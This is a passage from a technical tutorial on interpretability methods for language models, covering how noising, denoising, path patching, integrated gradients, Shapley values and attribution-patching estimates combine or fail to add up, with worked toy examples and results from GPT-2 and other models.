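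The interaction vanishes if the prompt change leaves either M or its bypass unchanged, or if their effects simply add in everything downstream. It should also be small when the two prompts are very similar. To test this, the paper ranked attention heads by noising effect and by denoising effect and computed the correlation between the two rankings. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where one word changes between singular and plural, and 0.603 on a gender-bias task. It was 0.513 on the Greater-Than task, where the model completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and the corrupted prompt has 01 as the last two digits of the first year. On the same task in the larger GPT-2 XL, the correlation was only 0.10.

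A correlation over all heads gives the order of the many heads that do almost nothing as much weight as the order of the important ones, so a low value doesn't prove that the important heads have changed rank. In the indirect-object task, however, the important heads do change rank. Head 9.9, which copies the right name to the output, ranks first by denoising and twelfth by noising.

In the indirect-object task, the correlation also depends heavily on the choice of prompts. It is 0.919 when the corrupted prompts swap the names. With three unrelated names it is 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it drops to 0.15. But swapping the names leaves all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help the model detect the repeated name, outside the top 26 by noising effect. With three unrelated names, one of them ranks second. Most of the induction heads' effect is interaction, so prompts that suppress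 the interaction also make these heads look unimportant.

Researchers often test discovery methods on transformers compiled with Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into weights, because they then know the correct circuit. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, so most effects add. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked the 129 Tracr programs in one benchmark collection and found no interaction above 0.00001 for any component or input pair in 99 of them. A discovery method that ignores interactions can therefore do well on these benchmarks and still fail on a trained model.

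### Several components at once

When a researcher ablates a group of components together, the members also interact with one another. For a group C, the paper proves that

joint noising effect of C = sum of the separate noising effects + sum of the cross-interactions

with one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more members. For two components, it is the joint effect minus the two separate ones. The toy gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and its OR version gives 1 − 0 − 0 = +1. A negative value means that each component matters less once the other is gone, and a positive value means that it matters more. The number of terms grows quickly. A group of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so nobody can measure all the terms one by one, but their total is easy to get by subtraction.

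Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran this test on the indirect-object circuit of Wang and colleagues, using 1,000 prompt pairs. Each pair had a clean sentence and a corrupted one with the same template but three unrelated names. The researchers ablated heads by patching in their activations from the corrupted sentence at every position.

| Heads ablated | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 ± 0.14 |
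| The 118 other heads | 1.44 ± 0.08 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 ± 0.15 |

Ablating everything does less damage than ablating the circuit alone, both on average and in 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs. The two separate effects sum to 6.19, and the cross-interaction between the groups is −2.52. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact (ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44) but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated (ablating them then raises the logit difference by 1.08). No single number therefore describes their contribution or the circuit's faithfulness, which depends on ablating exactly these heads.

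Inside the circuit, the interactions are just as large. These are some of the heads, with effects averaged over the 1,000 pairs:

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction term | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover (copies the right name to the output) | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition (steers name movers away from the repeated name) | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
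| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover (favours the wrong name) | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Head 9.6 looks helpful by one measure and harmful by the other. Heads 8.6 and 5.5 are the two most important in the model when measured by noising, but close to irrelevant when measured by denoising.

Across all 26 heads, the paper's figures for the denoising effects sum to 3.51 and those for the interaction terms to 2.15, so the noising effects sum to 5.66. The joint effect is 4.75, which leaves −0.91 for all 67 million cross-interactions. The noising sum is only about 19% above the joint effect, a mild failure to add up, even though the interaction terms of the three name movers alone total −4.28, because positive terms from other heads cancel them. A sum close to the total is therefore weak evidence that components act independently. Averaging over prompts can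 hide still more, since the denoising effects of 22 of the 26 heads vary between prompts by more than their average size.

### Sums across a cut

Some sums of separate effects don't equal the total effect even in a linear network, because they count the same effect twice. In the toy network without its ReLU, y = h and the total effect is 3. Noising a changes the output by 1, noising b by 2, and noising h by 3. These add up to 6 because a and b affect the output only through h, so h's effect already includes theirs.

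Effects can only be expected to sum to the total across a cut, which is a set of nodes or edges that every path from input to output crosses exactly once. In the toy example, {a, b} and {h} are both cuts, but {a, b, h} isn't. In a transformer, the heads of one layer don't form a cut because the residual stream carries information past them, so the stream entering the layer has to count as another component. All 144 heads of GPT-2 small don't form a cut either, because some paths pass through several heads and the token embeddings can reach the output without passing through any. There is therefore no reason to expect the heads' separate effects to sum to the total effect of switching the prompt.

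In the indirect-object circuit, the effects of heads along a chain overlap. S-inhibition heads use information from earlier heads that detect the repeated name, and all 36 pairs with one head of each type have negative cross-interactions. For example, heads 8.6 and 5.5 have separate noising effects of 1.21 and 1.08, which sum to about 2.30. Their cross-interaction is −0.50, so ablating both has an effect of only about 1.79.

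Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up circuit to show that denoising can restore a behaviour by patching only a cross-section of the circuit, while preserving the behaviour when everything else is noised requires keeping the whole circuit clean. In their example, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then reads both words and predicts "Prize". Denoising only has to restore the two paths by which the words enter the circuit, because everything after them then recomputes correctly. Noising has to leave three paths clean, including the link from the head to the neuron.

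#### Effects of whole paths

Scoring whole paths instead of nodes avoids double counting, because a path from input to output is never part of another such path. Path patching is a way to do this. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, copy parts of the graph until each path has its own copy of the input. For a network with two layer functions f₀ and f₁ and skip connections around them, the output becomes

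f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

where each x stands for one path. A researcher can now put the corrupted input into x₃ and leave the other three clean.

The four paths form a cut, but they can still interact inside f₁. Let f₀(x) = x and f₁(u) = u², with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0. The total effect is (1 + 1)² + 1 + 1 = 6. Denoising one path at a time gives effects that sum to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and noising one path at a time gives effects that sum to 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8. The first sum is 2 too low and the second is 2 too high, both because of the interaction between x₂ and x₃.

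Some "paths" in the literature cover only part of the route from input to output. When Wang and colleagues measured a head's direct path to the logits, they froze the other heads but not the MLPs, so the effect could still travel through MLPs. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) describes patching the direct path from MLP 10 to the logits, both alone and together with the path through MLP 11. Comparing the joint effect with the effects of patching each path separately would show how much the paths interact.

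Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, remove exactly one path by passing a change along it. If the previous node's output changes by Δ, the next node's output changes by

f(x + Δ) − f(x)

where x is that node's original input. This new change goes only to the following node on the path, and so on up to the logits. In the toy, a and b each lie on a single path, so the method returns the noising effects of 1 and 1 again, and the sum is still 2. Isolating a path removes other routes from its score, but not the dependence on what those routes are carrying.

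The sum of the method's edge scores is only meaningful over a cut, a set of edges that each path crosses once. To enter a benchmark that scores edges, Brunello and colleagues give every edge the full score of its path, and add the scores if an edge lies on several paths. A path with three edges and a score of 0.6 therefore contributes 1.8 to the sum of all edge scores. The search also drops paths below a threshold, so some of the effect may be missing from any sum.

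### Scores that add up by definition

Some methods avoid the problem by dividing up the total effect itself. Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), moves all inputs together along a straight line from the baseline (here the corrupted input) to the clean input. Each input's score is

(clean value − baseline value) × average gradient along the line

These scores sum to the change in output because they add up the small changes along the way. In the toy example, we apply the method to a and b as they move from (0, 0) to (1, 2). After a fraction t of the way, h = 3t − 2. The output stays at 0 until t = 2/3, and after that its gradient with respect to each of a and b is 1. Each average gradient is therefore 1/3, which gives a score of 1 × 1/3 = 1/3 for a and 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 for b.

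In practice, software averages the gradient over a limited number of steps. Ten evenly spaced steps ending at the clean input include four with a gradient of 1, so the toy's scores sum to 1.2. The sum is 1.02 with 100 steps and 1.002 with 1,000. If the gap between the sum and the total effect shrinks like this as steps are added, it is numerical error. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) measures the gap by dividing its total absolute size over all samples by the total absolute change in output. This keeps a few samples with almost no change in output from dominating the result.

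The components must also change together. If we integrate a's gradient from 0 to 1 while holding b at its clean value of 2, we get 1, a's exact noising effect. Doing the same for b gives another 1, so the sum is 2, which again doesn't match the total effect.

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) defines a hidden neuron's conductance as the part of the integrated gradients that flows through it. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) notes that the conductances of any single hidden layer sum to the change in output. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that this follows from the chain rule, since the hidden layer's activations trace a path as the input moves along a straight line from the baseline. Adding up the conductances of two successive layers therefore gives twice the change in output.

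Shapley values, which come from game theory, also add up to the total effect. Computing them involves switching components from corrupted to clean one at a time, recording each change in output, and averaging each component's changes over all possible orders. In the toy example, whichever of a and b is switched first gets 0 and the other gets 1, so each averages 1/2. For two components, the Shapley value is the denoising effect plus half the interaction term. An exact calculation for 26 heads would need about 67 million runs per prompt pair.

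Both (1/3, 2/3) and (1/2, 1/2) pass the check, and neither is wrong. Integrated gradients gives b the larger score because b changes by twice as much. Shapley values give the two equal scores because neither has any effect without the other. Only Shapley values satisfy all four axioms listed in *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025). These include the sum-to-total property and symmetry, which requires equal scores for components that contribute equally to every group. Someone who wants scores to reflect the size of the change has no reason to accept symmetry as stated.

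Many other splits would also pass this check. If we integrate along a path that moves a first and then b, a gets 0 and b gets 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats the path as one of the choices a study should report. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) argues that the sum-to-total property is the critical one for explaining a model, and that choosing an allocation means choosing how to summarise the values of all possible groups as one number per member. On that view, a correct sum shows that the scores divide up the right quantity but gives little evidence that each component got the right share.

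Forcing the scores to add up to the total effect also spreads the interaction over the individual scores, so a reader can no longer tell that a and b work only together. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) discusses methods that keep this information by splitting each component's score into pairwise terms. One of them, integrated Hessians, uses second derivatives to split integrated gradients into pairwise terms that still sum to the original scores.

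### Interpreting a failed sum

If a method guarantees that the separate effects sum to the total effect, as integrated gradients does, a mismatch that remains after adding more integration steps is an error. Failing to reproduce the total effect when patching a complete cut all at once is also an error. If the joint patch reproduces the total effect but the separate effects don't add up to it, the patching is probably correct and the mismatch has another cause.

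Separate effects may fail to add up to the total because the components don't form a cut or because the metric discards signs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied two induction heads in a two-layer model and patched the paths that their hypothesis treated as unimportant. They did this separately for the heads' values (the information that a head moves), queries and keys (which together determine its attention pattern). This left 35.9%, 51.3% and 46.7% of the effect unexplained, which adds up to 133.9%. Patching all these paths together left 71.8% unexplained. The metric was the average absolute change in loss, so opposite changes cancelled only when they happened together, and the separate effects could add up to more than the total even in a linear network.

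Probabilities cause a similar problem because they saturate. Suppose two heads each raise the logit difference between two possible answers by 3, starting from 0, and together raise it by 6. In probabilities, either head alone raises the right answer from 50% to about 95%, and both together raise it to 99.8%. The separate gains are about 45 percentage points each, but the total gain is under 50, so the heads look like an OR gate even though their effects on the logit difference add exactly.

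With these causes ruled out, the gap reflects how the components combine in the model. Comparing both directions of patching narrows down the possibilities:

| Arrangement | Denoising effects | Noising effects | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition (y = a + b − 2) | 1 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 3 |
| AND (the toy network) | 0 + 0 | 1 + 1 | 1 |
| OR (y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)) | 1 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 1 |
| Chain (p = x, q = p, y = q) | 1 + 1 | 1 + 1 | 1 |
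| Majority vote of five identical components | 0 five times | 0 five times | 1 |

The vote adapts an example from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Switching one voter never changes the result, so each voter has zero effect in both directions, and its interaction term is also 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0. The result changes only when at least three voters are switched together.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts a circuit's edges by running a discovery method twice, once with noising and once with denoising. Edges found only by noising are labelled AND, edges found only by denoising are labelled OR, and edges found by both are labelled ADDER, meaning that they contribute independently. To test the labels on the indirect-object task, Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges into the same node. Removing a second AND edge made little further difference,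 removing just one OR edge had little effect, and removing two ADDER edges did clearly more damage than removing one. The labels depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, some ADDER edges will appear only there and be labelled AND, so Chen and colleagues keep the two circuits about equal in size.

Real components don't always fit these gates. A negative interaction term suggests that there is a backup, but it doesn't identify it. Wang and colleagues labelled eight heads as backup name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of them, 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, have negative interaction terms but matter about as much whether or not the name movers are ablated. Head 10.2 has a small interaction term of −0.07, yet its noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are ablated. Under the same ablation, head 11.2, whose interaction term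 is almost zero, switches from hurting the model (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). To find a backup, one has to ablate the head it backs up and measure the backup's effect again.

Such a test can also correct a published account of a circuit. The original study of the Greater-Than task describes the early MLPs mostly as a chain, which would make their cross-interactions negative. But ablating MLP 1 lowers performance by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, and ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. The two MLPs seem to do overlapping work, so each partly compensates when the other is ablated.

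Backups usually compensate for only part of a loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70%, in which case noising would measure only 30% of a head's real contribution. An underestimate of that size can be enough to reverse a ranking of components. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) found that the name movers as a group had a noising effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for their backups. When they held various downstream components at their clean values to prevent compensation, and averaged over different choices of which ones to hold, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. However, holding all eligible downstream heads fixed during circuit search made the circuits worse on GPT-2 and Llama by all three of their measures. On a Qwen model, it made the circuits more specific to the task, but less faithful and less necessary to the behaviour.

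## Checking gradient-based scores against real patching

The effects in the previous section came from real patches. Attribution patching only estimates them, and the estimates can be badly wrong. In the toy network, the gradient of y at the clean input is 1 for both a and b. Noising changes a by −1 and b by −2, so attribution patching predicts drops of 1 and 2, whereas the exact drops are 1 and 1. The estimate for b is double the true effect because y stops falling once h reaches zero, which the gradient at the clean input does not capture.

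Gradients in trained models can vary just as much between the start and end values. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) set three attention heads to values between 0.01 and 0.99 and recomputed the gradient at each. On single examples, the gradient rose and fell and changed sign. It changed steadily only when accumulated over many examples.

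### How to run the audit

With 144 heads, as in GPT-2 small, a researcher can simply patch everything and compare. Neurons are another matter. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion of them to patch for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. An audit at that scale has to rely on a sample:

1. Match the direction of patching. A gradient at the clean input estimates noising, and a gradient at the corrupted input estimates denoising. Comparing an estimate with the wrong one adds the interaction term to the error.
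2. Rank the components by the absolute size of their estimates, but keep the signs.
3. Draw components from the top of the ranking, from both sides of the cutoff for inclusion in the circuit, and from the remainder. For the remainder, split the ranking into equal groups and draw at random from each.
4. Patch every drawn component exactly, with the same prompts and metric as the estimates.
5. Report the signed error (true effect minus estimate), the absolute error, the rank agreement and the misses, separately for each part of the ranking.

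A miss is a component outside the selection whose true effect is large enough to belong in it. Patching the top of the ranking identifies selected components whose true effects are too small, but only the other two samples can reveal misses. Suppose a researcher ranks 1,000 components, keeps 50, patches the next 50 as the boundary, and draws 60 of the remaining 900. If 3 of the 60 are misses, there are probably about 45 among the 900. Even if none are, the sample only rules out a miss rate above about 5% (with 95% confidence), so there could still be more than 40 misses among the 900.

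Errors of +0.3 and −0.3 average to zero, but their absolute values average to 0.3, so the average signed error can be small even when the estimates are poor. A signed error that is consistently positive or negative is easier to correct, because one can subtract it.

### What a high correlation can hide

A method's estimates can correlate almost perfectly with exact patching and still be the wrong size, because multiplying every estimate by ten leaves all correlations and ranks unchanged. *When Attribution Patching Lies* tested about 2,500 features that a sparse autoencoder (a relative of the transcoder) had learned from GPT-2 small's residual stream at layer 9. The correlation between attribution patching and exact patching was 0.9996, yet a second-order correction, described below, reduced the average absolute error by 85.5%.

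Rank correlations are also insensitive to mistakes near the cutoff. In the same paper's test on the indirect-object task, head 4.11 of GPT-2 small has a true effect of 0.765, the 7th largest. Attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th, so a researcher who kept the top 26 heads, the size of Wang and colleagues' circuit, would just miss it. Moving one head from 7th to 27th in an otherwise perfect ranking of 144 heads leaves Spearman's rank correlation at 0.999.

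The overlap between the estimated and true top heads is more informative. Attribution patching found 8 of the top 10, 19 of the top 20 and 25 of the top 26. The correction raised these to 9, 20 and 26, but Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, did not reflect the improvement, going from 0.568 to 0.567.

### The second-order error

To see where the error comes from, write M(a) for the metric as a function of one component's activation a, and δ for the change that patching makes. Taylor's theorem gives

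M(a + δ) = M(a) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where g is the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives, both with respect to a. Attribution patching keeps only g · δ, so

error = true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

If H changes along the path from a to a + δ at a rate of at most L, the remainder is at most L|δ|³/6. For small changes, the quadratic term therefore dominates. *When Attribution Patching Lies* compares it with the estimate itself to obtain a reliability score:

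reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |g · δ|

In the earlier example, the metric is the square of an activation, and patching changes the activation from 3 to 2. The estimate was −6 and the true effect was −5. The quadratic term is ½ × 2 × (−1)² = 1, so the score is 1/6. Adding the term to the estimate gives exactly −5.

The curvature in H is that of the whole network downstream of the component, so the local curvature of a neuron's own activation function can't replace it. In three model families, the two curvatures differed by factors of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the local curvature produced errors above 750%.

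H is far too large to write out, but the correction needs only the product Hδ. Software computes g, differentiates the number g · δ to get Hδ, and then multiplies by δ. An appendix of the paper describes a shortcut that uses one product for all components. With this shortcut, the Hessian-vector correction takes about three times as long as attribution patching. However, to second order, each component's correction then also includes half of its interaction with every other component, which patching that component alone would not measure.

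For large changes, the remainder matters too. The multi-step version divides δ into K equal steps and recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each:

estimate = Σ [gₖ · (δ/K) + ½ (δ/K)ᵀHₖ(δ/K)]

Using K correction steps instead of one divides the bound on the remainder by K². Suppose the metric is a³ and patching changes a from 1 to 3, so the true effect is 26. Attribution patching gives 6, one correction step gives 18, and two steps give 24. Doubling K from 1 to 2 therefore cuts the error from 8 to 2, the expected factor of four.

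### Results by model and task

The paper's main metric is the average absolute error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The corrupted prompts have a random token in one position for the Greater-Than and factual-completion tasks, and swapped names for the indirect-object task.

| Task and model | Attribution patching | One correction step | Five steps |
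|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Indirect object, Pythia-410M | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Indirect object, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% |
| Indirect object, Gemma-2-2B | 16.53% | 9.07% | 6.58% |
| Indirect object, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% |
| Greater-Than, Pythia-410M | 35.68% | 25.55% | 21.47% |
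| Greater-Than, Gemma-2-2B | 7.41% | 0.62% | – |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.51% | 7.75% | 6.51% |
| Factual, Pythia-410M | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |
| Factual, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.57% | 35.79% | 32.06% |
| Factual, Gemma-2-2B | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Factual, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |
| Factual, Gemma-2-9B | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% |

On the indirect-object task, five correction steps remove most of the error in four of the five models. In the fifth, Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error. The paper's explanation is that patching changes the activations too much for a quadratic approximation. A simple example is the metric 1/(1 + a) with a changing from 0 to 3. The true effect is −0.75 and attribution patching gives −3, but one correction step gives +6, which has the wrong sign. Three steps give −0.20.

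The errors on the factual tasks are harder to explain because they remain large even after five steps. Integrated gradients applied to one head at a time should converge to that head's exact patching effect, but with ten steps the error is still 40.57% on Gemma-2-2B and 63.91% on Pythia-410M. More steps don't help on Pythia-410M's indirect-object task either, where the error is 17.26% with 10 steps and 18.47% with 35. Error from curvature should shrink as steps are added, so a plateau more likely means that the estimate and the reference measure slightly different interventions. Checking whether both change the same activations at the same token positions would help test this.

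The error of attribution patching also depends on the component being patched. The median relative error was about 4% to 7% across all heads and about 42% to 45% for the residual stream. For neurons, it was about 33% to 35% when the patch was applied before the activation function and 4% to 6% when it was applied after, because the later patch skips the nearest nonlinear step.

### What the reliability score catches

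*When Attribution Patching Lies* proposes computing the score for every component and correcting only the components whose score exceeds a threshold. The paper tested this on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its relative error was above 50%. At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the components, with 89% recall and 36% precision. At these rates, for every 1,000 components, the score would correctly flag about 144 bad estimates, miss about 18, and raise about 256 false alarms.

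These rates don't transfer well even within one model. In another of the paper's experiments on Pythia-410M, the same threshold flagged only 7% of components. The score does much better if one ignores the components with the smallest effects, where relative errors are unstable anyway. Outside the bottom quarter, the area under its ROC curve is above 0.97 in all the models tested, compared with 0.70 for the Pythia-410M sample as a whole. (A score that ranks at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.)

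Head 4.11 scores 1.32, so the method flags it. But the actual error is 3.4 times the estimate, so the remainder is larger than the quadratic term. One correction step raises the estimate from 0.174 to 0.404 and the rank from 27th to 12th, but closes less than 40% of the gap to 0.765.

The score fails in the toy network. With a held at 1, the output is y = ReLU(b − 1), which is a straight line around the clean value b = 2. Its curvature there is zero, so the reliability score and the correction are both 0, and the estimated drop stays at 2. The derivation assumes that second derivatives exist and change gradually along the whole path, and the kink at b = 1 violates this assumption. Using five steps would give an estimate of 1.2, because the later gradients come from beyond the kink, but a perfect reliability score gives no reason to run them.

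Smooth activation functions such as GELU, which most language models use, can cause the same failure. Suppose patching changes a GELU neuron's input from 4 to −4. Its output falls by 4, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a fall of 8. The function is almost straight at 4, so the score is below 0.01. A low score therefore can't replace exact patching, and an audit should include some components that the score didn't flag.

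### Bounding what attribution patching misses

Kramár and colleagues had already identified two reasons why attribution patching misses important components, one of which is saturation. If a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, small changes to the attention score make almost no difference, but a large change can redirect the head. For example, suppose the attention weight is a sigmoid of the attention score, and patching lowers that score from 8 to −2. The weight falls by 0.88, but the gradient predicts a fall of about 0.003. The reliability score would flag this case with a value of about 5, but one correction step would raise the predicted fall only to 0.02.

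The other reason is that direct and indirect effects can cancel. If a component has a direct effect of 1.0 and an indirect effect of −0.8, its total effect is 0.2. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 25% too large, the estimated total is zero and the component disappears from the ranking.

Their method, AtP\*, addresses saturation by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after them. It addresses cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Researchers then patch the highest-ranked components exactly, which removes false positives but can't recover components that are still ranked too low.

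Kramár and colleagues provide a statistical bound on the effects of components outside the top of the ranking. They repeatedly patch random subsets of components and, for each lower-ranked component, compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average of those that don't. A significance test gives the smallest effect size that they can rule out for all of these components at once, at 90%, 99% or 99.9% confidence. This takes far less compute than patching each component, but it assumes that effects roughly add up within a subset. Strong interactions, such as those among the heads of the indirect-object circuit, can bias the result. They evaluate only the rankings, not how close the estimated effect sizes are to the true ones.

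### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) replaces the gradient with the conserving signal mentioned in the first section. Its rules hold constant the divisor in each normalisation and the ratio of each activation function's output to its input. Where a model multiplies two signals, the rules assign half the credit to each. The method requires the same amount of computation as attribution patching.

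On 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts, relevance patching raised the correlation with exact patching for MLP outputs from 0.195 to 0.992 in GPT-2 small and from 0.006 to 0.956 in GPT-2 large. For attention outputs in GPT-2 small, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.979 to 0.962. On the largest model, Qwen2-7B, relevance patching improved all three correlations, but only to between 0.549 and 0.622.

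These are all correlations, so the sizes of the estimates may still be wrong, and the rules give some reason to expect that. If we treat the squared activation as a signal multiplied by itself, relevance patching estimates −3 for the change from 3 to 2. The true value is −5, so the gradient's estimate of −6 is closer. For a change from 3 to 0, relevance patching gives exactly −9, while the gradient gives −18. Relevance patching is exact in this example when patching sets the activation to zero, because the rule divides up the whole output, but patching normally substitutes a value from another prompt. In the toy network, relevance patching and the gradient both give 1 and 2.

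*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses gradient-based scores to find the neurons behind subject-verb agreement, and uses integrated gradients as a robustness check. Both methods are approximations and can be wrong in the same way, so a match between them is weaker evidence than a match with a sample of exact patches.

### Correcting estimates from a few exact patches

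An audit's exact measurements can also improve the estimates it didn't check. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) does this with a method called Guided-AP. For each layer, the method ranks the neurons by estimated effect, splits the ranking into eight equal groups and patches eight random neurons from each. It then adds the median error of these 64 to every unmeasured estimate. It uses another 192 exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

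This works because errors within a prompt often have the same sign. On Gemma-2-9B, for roughly half of the combinations of layer and prompt, at least three quarters of the errors had the same sign. The following comparison of methods uses the indirect-object task, with 14,336 neurons per layer. The error here is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects, so the percentages aren't comparable with those for the top five heads.

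| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| The same, plus exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| AtP\*, plus exact patches of the largest estimates | 1.286% | 3.46 |
| One-step Hessian-vector correction of 256 neurons | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 125.24 |

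The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than exactly patching all 14,336. Exact patches run efficiently in batches, and in another of the paper's timings one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 of them. It is worth checking whether exact patching would be faster before using a second-order correction. More steps wouldn't have helped much here, since most of the remaining error came from the roughly 14,000 uncorrected neurons.

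The shift needs to be computed from a random sample. Zhang and colleagues also tried computing it from the errors of the 256 largest estimates. Compared with using no shift, this multiplied the total error by 1.93 on the indirect-object task and by 1.80 on subject-verb agreement, and reduced it by 3% on factual completion. Errors at the top of a ranking are a poor guide to errors further down, so an audit also needs to sample the lower-ranked estimates.

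Zhang and colleagues also made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts and used each head's average error to correct its estimated average effect on 100 new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. On the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%, probably because the measurements had favoured prompts on which a head's estimate was large. A correction learned on one set of prompts therefore needs to be checked with exact measurements on the prompts where it will be used.

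## Checking an attribution graph against interventions in the original model

Patching the original model can also test an attribution graph. A path from feature A through feature B to the output implies that suppressing A will weaken B and thereby change the output by a certain amount. This prediction can fail even if every sum in the graph is correct.

In the toy network at x = 1, the edge from b to h has a weight of 2, and y equals h. Removing b lowers h by 2, from 1 to −1, as the graph predicts. But y falls by only 1 because the ReLU stops it at 0, whereas the path through h predicts a fall of 2.

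### Why correct sums can give wrong predictions

The edges describe how each node's value adds up on one prompt but leave out thresholds. The local replacement model includes the thresholds, so rerunning it with b removed gives the right answer, y = 0. A rerun also lets inactive features switch on, whereas a graph normally includes only active ones. For example, Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that stay off because features for known entities suppress them. By default, the graph for a question about Michael Jordan omits these features, even though the model may answer because they are off.

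A rerun doesn't update the error nodes, because the local replacement model treats them as constants. With the transcoder that outputs 0 in place of b, the error node is 2 at x = 1. If an intervention halves x, the error node stays at 2 and the local replacement model gives h = 0.5 + 0 + 2 − 2 = 0.5, so y = 0.5. In the real network, h = −0.5 and y = 0.

A transcoder with no reconstruction error can still misrepresent the mechanism. Suppose three MLP layers form a chain in which p = x, q = p and y = q. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce all three outputs with a single feature that reads x at the first layer and writes the correct value to every layer. The graph needs no error nodes and all its sums are exact, but it has no link from q to y. Setting q to 0 in the original network sets y to 0, whereas the graph implies that y would not change.

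*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this failure in a small Boolean model whose real mechanism is known. The transcoders replaced multi-step chains with sums of single-step circuits that still matched the model's behaviour. Sparsity penalties can encourage this because using one feature incurs a smaller penalty than using three.

Ameisen and colleagues noticed a possible case in a language model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders has a path of length 7 consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapses into features at layer 1. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show. If the original model works this way too, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the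 mechanism, even though it is shorter and easier to read.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) treat an attribution graph as a hypothesis about a substitute model. The graph becomes a finding about the original model only when someone intervenes in that model and measures the effect on its output. They add that intervening reduces the dependence on the substitute model but doesn't remove it, because the manipulated features still belong to the transcoder.

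### Constrained and iterative patching

A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, which makes it awkward to switch off. Subtracting its contribution at each layer as the model runs can double-count its effect. Suppose a feature accounts for an output of 1 at layer 2 and another 1 at layer 3, and in the original model layer 3 copies layer 2. Subtracting 1 at layer 2 brings its output to 0. Layer 3 then also computes 0, and subtracting the feature's contribution there gives −1. The two layers' total output has fallen by 3, although the feature contributed only 2.

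Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Run the model on the prompt and store every MLP output and attention pattern.
2. Choose a new activation for the feature and a range of layers to patch. The last layer in the range is the intervention layer.
3. For each layer in the range, multiply the change in activation by the feature's decoder vector for that layer, and add the result to the stored MLP output.
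4. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these values and the attention patterns at their stored values. Let all later MLPs compute normally.
5. Record the changes in later features and in the logits.

In the example, this sets both layers to 0, so the total falls by 2.

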